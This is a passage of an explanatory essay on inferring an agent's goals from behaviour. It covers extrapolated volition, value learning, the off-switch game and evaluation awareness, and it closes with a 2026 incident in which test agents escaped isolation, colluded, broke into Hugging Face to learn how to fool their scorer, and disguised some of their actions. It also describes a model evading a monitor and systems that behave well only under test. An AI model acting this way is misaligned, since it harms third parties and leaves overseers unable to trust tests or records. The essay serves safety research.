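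A person's complete policy already includes what she would say after a thousand years of thought. Simulating that reflection therefore adds no data, but the observer can use it to decide which entries in the policy to trust. Instead of modelling the person's mistakes, the observer relies on her to find and correct them. This requires assuming that people become wiser when they reflect in the simulated environment and that they report their conclusions sincerely. A perverse person, who always acts against her own wishes, would recommend whatever she hated most, even after a thousand years of thought.

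In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) starts from a simpler case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who hands him box A has followed his decision but not his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extends this to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wish they were. He proposes that a powerful AI should act where the extrapolated wishes of humankind agree, and should require more agreement to act than to hold back.

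The extrapolation may also use information about the agent's mind. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. Examining his mind reveals that he simply hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to be free of his hatred one day. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition. But somebody has to decide that Fred's belief about hatred should count for more than the hatred itself, because data about his brain don't determine that.

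### Who sets the conditions?

Simulated reflection requires the same kind of decision throughout, because somebody has to choose how long the person reflects, in what company, with which books, and which changes in her count as growth and which as damage. If the results depend on these choices, whoever makes them partly chooses the resulting values. Critics of Christiano's proposal worried that a person alone in a box might become resentful or ill, retreat into simulated pleasures, or be led by small early decisions to very different conclusions. Christiano replied that she could begin by creating a pleasant place to live and a community of simulated colleagues, but choosing her colleagues may be the most important of those early decisions.

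*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* criticises the plan for leaving all the details of how to extrapolate values to the simulated people. It favours identifying the procedure humans use to make decisions and idealising it according to that procedure's own criteria. The observer would then have to find those criteria in the brain and settle what happens when they conflict, which is the problem the simulated people were supposed to solve.

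*On the limits of idealized values* examines the philosophical view behind these proposals, that what you should value is what an idealised version of you would value. It raises problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity, and concludes that the view is ill-suited to providing a privileged and authoritative standard of value unless certain strong empirical assumptions hold. One helpful assumption would be that nearly all sensible ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusions. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* gives a reason to doubt this, since people's moral views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings and on what wins them status there.

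Some philosophers suspect that any idealisation relies on an outside standard, because its purpose is to produce the right answers. Dale Dorsey replies that the view that a person's good depends on her own attitudes requires us to idealise those attitudes, though not in the way most of its defenders do. If he is right, idealising isn't arbitrary in itself, but the observer still has to know which idealisation the view requires.

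Yudkowsky accepts much of the objection. He says that choosing to let humanity decide is still a choice, and that different starting points might lead to different results, each best by its own standards. He replies that the starting point only has to be good enough for people to correct it. The simulated people would also be asked how they want the extrapolation to work, and they could replace it with something else. But not every starting point qualifies. A procedure that replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the movements of its leaves would not be extrapolating Fred's volition, and Fred could already tell us that today.

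Fred's present opinion becomes a poor test when the reflection goes far beyond what he can follow. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. With a veto, they might have blocked something that people now regard as moral progress. But without a veto, Fred has no protection against a procedure that slowly turns him into somebody else.

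How much the objection matters therefore depends on the question. Any reasonable conditions will lead Fred to box B. For harder questions, an observer with unlimited computing power could simulate his reflection under thousands of different conditions and rely only on the conclusions they all share. Yudkowsky similarly suggests surveying possible starting points to see whether one stands out. The observer would still have to decide which conditions to include. There will probably be no shared conclusions if she includes brainwashing, but leaving it out means judging that it isn't reflection. Almost everyone would agree with that judgement, but they wouldn't agree on whether to include reflection in a monastery, in a political party or on a drug that makes Fred kinder.

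## What does this mean for learning human values and for judging the goals of AI systems?

Somebody who has extrapolated Fred's wishes will probably want a machine to act on them. How serious a mistake is then depends on how much the machine can do. A shopping assistant that misjudges Fred's taste buys the wrong cheese, but a machine that runs a country on the same misjudgement could do a great deal of harm.

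### Ambitious and narrow value learning

*Value learning* means having an AI system learn what people want instead of giving it a goal in advance. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on Arbital, describes two ends of a scale. *Ambitious value learning* tries to learn what a person wants for the very long run, as a utility function that a machine could maximise without limit. The machine could go on pursuing her goals even if she died tomorrow. *Narrow value learning* tries to learn the subgoals she is pursuing now, such as having an appointment on Tuesday and not inconveniencing anyone, and doesn't try to improve on her plans for her life.

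Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to narrow tasks, such as making appointments, as well as to broad ones, because any reward function fits any policy under some planner. But much less is at stake in a narrow task. They proved that a helper who knows nothing about the planner can't guarantee a loss below half the largest possible one. Half the largest loss is ten minutes if a navigation app chooses between two routes that differ by 20 minutes, but it could be a catastrophe if a machine can reshape a civilisation.

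An ambitious learner also has to rely on its utility function in situations far from any it has observed. Suppose an assistant notices that a woman turns down meetings whenever she can. In the weeks it has observed, she had between 5 and 15 free hours. Her choices fit a utility function that adds 1 for each free hour. They also fit one that stops rising at 20 hours and then falls because she would miss her colleagues. Under either function, the assistant should decline Thursday's meeting. But if it maximises the simpler one without limit, it will decline all her meetings from then on.

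An observer with her complete policy could settle this by looking up what she does in emptier weeks. But the policy wouldn't help with questions on which she has no stable view. Christiano's examples include how to weigh our own welfare against other people's, which creatures matter, and what to do with technologies nobody has foreseen. People often answer even simple questions of this kind inconsistently, and he doubts that there is a unified notion of "what I want" in many of these cases.

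The Google Maps model of route preferences is a narrow learner that improved the app's recommendations. Rawat and Rust say that it captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The app uses it only to rank routes much like those in the data, and a driver who dislikes a route can take another. A city couldn't use the same model to find out whether its residents would be happier with shorter commutes and smaller houses.

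Christiano concedes that narrow learning may not be enough, because we will eventually want machines to make plans that no person would have thought of. He still thinks it can achieve more than it seems to. People have clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and finding out what they want. A machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals and leave the question of what the resources are for until later. It could also use what it knows about a person's short-term aims to correct mistakes in her reasoning while she works out her values. People with good assistants may also be able to carry out very sophisticated plans one short step at a time.

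The weak point is the phrase "in control". If an assistant asks for a woman's approval at every step but chooses beforehand what she sees, she is in control by one definition and not by another. According to Arbital, the machine needs a robust version of this concept. Christiano replies that it doesn't need one for cases where people's intuitions conflict, and that it can keep asking as circumstances change. That looks easier than settling population ethics, but the definition still has to hold up when a machine is trying hard to get things done within it.

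### Keeping the machine uncertain

A machine that is sure of its inferred utility function has no reason to listen to people. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan proposed what is now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and a machine act together and both receive the person's reward, but only she knows the reward function. The machine therefore has a reason to watch her, ask questions and hold back when it is unsure, and she has a reason to show it what she wants.

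*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same researchers, shows how this could make a machine accept being switched off. A robot about to book a flight might estimate a 70% chance that the flight suits its owner, which would have a value of 10 to her, and a 30% chance that it doesn't, which would have a value of −10. It can book at once, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide.

| What the robot does | Value if the flight suits her | Value if it doesn't | Expected value |
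|---|---|---|---|
| Books at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits, and she never errs | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Waits, and she errs 10% of the time | 9 | −1 | 6 |
| Waits, and she errs 40% of the time | 6 | −4 | 3 |

If she never errs, waiting is at least as good as anything else the robot can do. With $U$ for the unknown value of the flight,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

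But if the robot thinks she errs more than 30% of the time, it expects to do better by booking without waiting.

So the robot's willingness to defer depends on its model of her mistakes, and that model can be wrong. Suppose the robot knows about prices and travel times but has no concept of air pollution, which she cares about. She turns down eight of the first 20 flights that it rates as good. She is right each time, but the robot can only explain the refusals as errors, so it puts her error rate at 40% and stops asking. Ryan Carey constructed cases of this kind in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), where a mistake in how the programmers set up the possible rewards removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

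Unlimited data don't help here either. A robot that had the owner's complete policy would already know how she would answer, so it would learn nothing by waiting. It would still have the uncertainty that behaviour can't remove, such as whether she wants what she chooses or the opposite. If it gave both possibilities equal weight, her decision would give it no information about what she wants. Waiting would then be worth 2, and the robot would book at once. An assistance game therefore still needs normative assumptions, which are now part of the robot's model of the person, and it is safe only if they are roughly right.

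In narrow tasks, an AI system can infer people's goals from their behaviour well enough to help them. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for people building things in a version of the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant considerably reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building. Most choices a player makes while building a house are easy to interpret.

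### A language model as the agent observed

AI systems are much closer than people are to the agent in the theorems, because an experimenter can copy an AI system, reset it and give it any history she can write. If she has a language model's weights, she can compute the probability of each possible next word directly, so she doesn't need to repeat trials.

Mazeika and colleagues used some of these advantages in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in a sentence, from a list of 500. They put each question many times and in both orders, and then fitted a utility with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ to every outcome, so that

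$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a relative of the Boltzmann rule, and it makes predictions that can fail. If all the spreads are equal, and a model picks $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$ 84% of the time, it should pick $x$ over $z$ about 98% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better than smaller ones. Circular preferences also became rarer with size and made up less than 1% of cases in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems in a meaningful sense, and that some of these are disturbing. They estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

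The coherence is real, but the exchange rate is much less certain. It comes from utilities that grow with the logarithm of the number of lives, so the same rate also means that the gap in utility between one Japanese and one American life is no bigger than the gap between one American life and ten. The questions force a choice, so a model that values all lives equally cannot give that answer, and any slight leaning in its answers becomes a preference. When the results are averaged over the two orders, a model that always picks the first option gets 50% and counts as indifferent, although a fixed habit would describe its answers just as well. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested similar survey methods in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) and found that models' apparent cultural preferences changed a lot with the format of the question.

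Questionnaires are also only one kind of environment. To show that GPT-4o has this utility function, researchers would have to find the same preferences when the model allocates ambulances or medicines, and no matter what character it has been told to play.

Other researchers apply IRL to language models directly. Here the observer often has something that no observer of a mouse has, a copy of the agent from before its last stage of training. In that stage, developers commonly reward good answers and penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier self. If $\pi_0$ is the earlier model and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, the best possible result gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability

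$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If training raised the chance of a polite answer from 20% to 80% and lowered the chance of a rude one from 80% to 20%, the reward for the polite answer must be $\lambda \log 16 \approx 2.8\lambda$ higher than the reward for the rude one. The last term leaves one unknown number for each question, much as potential shaping leaves one for each room.

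Real training doesn't reach this optimum. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) inferred rewards from the writing of small models trained to avoid toxic language. The best inferred reward agreed with human judgements of toxicity more than 80% of the time. They also found that quite different rewards explained the same models.

Even a perfect reconstruction of the training reward might not reveal the model's goal. Levine warns that a trained agent often doesn't seek its training reward, especially in environments unlike those where it trained. He cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the end. They could not have discovered this without moving the coin. The example of the mouse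 and the lamp has the same ambiguity, which more environments can remove if somebody thinks of the right ones.

### What agents were told to want

Researchers can measure how much behaviour reveals about goals by assigning goals to agents and testing whether an observer can recover them. Starace and Soule did this in *Behavioral Inference at Scale* with Llama 3.1-8B, a small, openly available language model. They instructed it to play 36 characters, each with one of four motivations and one of nine moral outlooks. The motivations were to gather wealth, stay safe, explore or finish quickly. The outlooks came from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, where each character is good, neutral or evil, and also lawful, neutral or chaotic.

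The characters moved around grids in which 81% of the squares held an encounter designed to test their values, such as meeting an officer who offers power in return for help with a corrupt scheme. After filtering, 10,338 episodes remained, with about 1.2 million steps in total. Starace and Soule trained neural networks on most of the episodes and tested the networks on the rest.

| What the network had to identify | Possibilities | Accuracy by guessing | Best accuracy | Information recovered |
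|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | 25% | 98–100% | 1.95 of 2.00 bits |
| Moral outlook | 9 | 11% | 34.0% | 0.52 of 3.17 bits |

The "belief systems" in the experiment are moral outlooks, not beliefs about facts. The experiment compares two kinds of goal, a division that resembles the one between narrow and ambitious value learning. A character that wants wealth keeps picking up treasure, but one that helps a stranger may be kind, expect a favour in return or want an ally, and the help looks the same in each case.

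The 34% isn't a limit on what behaviour can reveal. Older kinds of network reached only 24%, however large they were, and Starace and Soule leave open whether a better method would beat the newer one. Their observers also never chose an environment. An experimenter who suspected that a helpful character wanted favours in return could test this by having it meet strangers who can never repay it.

Some of the labels may also be wrong, because each episode is labelled with the instruction the model received, which the model may not have followed. In one episode, a "chaotic evil" character turned down the chance to terrorise prisoners and reported the abuse to the authorities. Starace and Soule suspect that Llama's safety training was responsible. If so, some of the networks' errors reflect Llama's failure to act as a villain rather than the difficulty of recognising one. Even so, chaotic evil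 was the easiest outlook to identify, at 59.4%, and lawful neutral was the hardest, at 23.2%. The networks did worse on behaviour from other language models, and they needed thousands of labelled examples, which nobody has for the goals of a real AI system.

### Deception requires a belief and a goal

Safety researchers would like a *deception detector*, a method that flags when an AI system is trying to mislead people. To test one, they need examples they know are deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples don't yet exist. Strategic deception means trying to give somebody a false belief to achieve a goal, so to label a case, researchers have to know what the system believes and wants. That is hard, and Smith and colleagues think the answer may even be underdetermined for current language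 models.

A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then play in the garden when let out. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. To help tell which, an experimenter can watch what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs.

The same doubt arises over a language model that summarised loan applications. Its developers rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities without representing the monitor. Smith and colleagues expect that it acquired a habit, because the training task was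 so narrow, but they say that finding out would take further investigation.

Researchers can vary a model's situation far more easily than a dog's, but a new prompt may change more than the situation. A model prompted to play a crooked salesman may be deceiving the customer or only acting a part. If a model repeats a false statement from its prompt, it may be lying or may now believe the statement. Smith and colleagues show that prompts do sometimes seem to change what a model believes. The experimenter wants to change the environment while keeping the agent the same, and with a language model she can't be sure she has done so. Probes of the model's internal state may help identify its beliefs, but using them raises the same question of which examples to trust.

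### An agent that recognises the test

An AI system that behaves well in a test may have good behaviour as its goal, or it may have a different goal and believe it is being watched. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

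Recognising a test also affects behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the experimenters found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. So part of the improvement may come from recognising the test. Both studies used models from 2025. Current models are much more capable, so they may well be better at recognising tests.

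Suppose a system gains 1 by cheating in real use and loses 9 if it cheats in a test. It does better to cheat whenever it thinks the chance of a test is below 10%. If tests look exactly like real use and make up 5% of what it sees, it cheats everywhere, and an observer catches it. If they make up 20%, it behaves well everywhere, including in real use. The dangerous case is a system that can tell tests from real use, because it behaves well in every test and cheats the rest of the time.

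This problem largely disappears for an observer with the complete policy, because the table has an entry for every history, including those that would convince the system that all testing has stopped. If the system would cheat then, the entry records it. Real experimenters have to write such a history themselves and make it good enough to fool a system that may have read about how people test AI systems. Bellot and colleagues' bounds don't make up for this, because they apply only when the observer already knows what the system values.

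A system might also believe that any evidence could be faked, and so never cheat, whatever its history. It would have the same complete policy as a system that wants to behave well. No behavioural test could distinguish the two, though the difference wouldn't matter to anyone relying on them as long as neither system changes.

### A motive inferred after the fact

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to establish why. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked on the case with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined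 the attack.

The break-in fits at least two motives. The agents may have wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, or to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR concludes that learning about the scorer seems to have been the main motive. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many of the agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so a stolen solution would have been of little use.

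The conclusion also depends on what the agents believed. They had found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, but they thought the scorer would check how they got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Someone who knew how the scorer worked but saw only the agents' actions would not understand why they broke into another company to pass a test. The agents' false belief explains the break-in, and the investigators learned of that belief from the agents' written reasoning.

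This kind of evidence has weaknesses. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had disguised some of their actions in the record, though all the cases METR found were small, obvious trials. The agents didn't seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning, and the investigators aren't sure why. Levine notes that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so future investigators may have less of it to read.

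There was also too much text for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the agents. METR's chief scientist told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the model was "very credulous" about the agents' account of themselves. OpenAI had also set the investigation's scope, which left out whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

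The theorems about many environments address that question, and it should be possible to investigate it in an AI system. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data. An obvious experiment would be to give the same agents the same tasks, tell them truthfully how the scorer works and see whether they still attack anybody. The investigators couldn't try this on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
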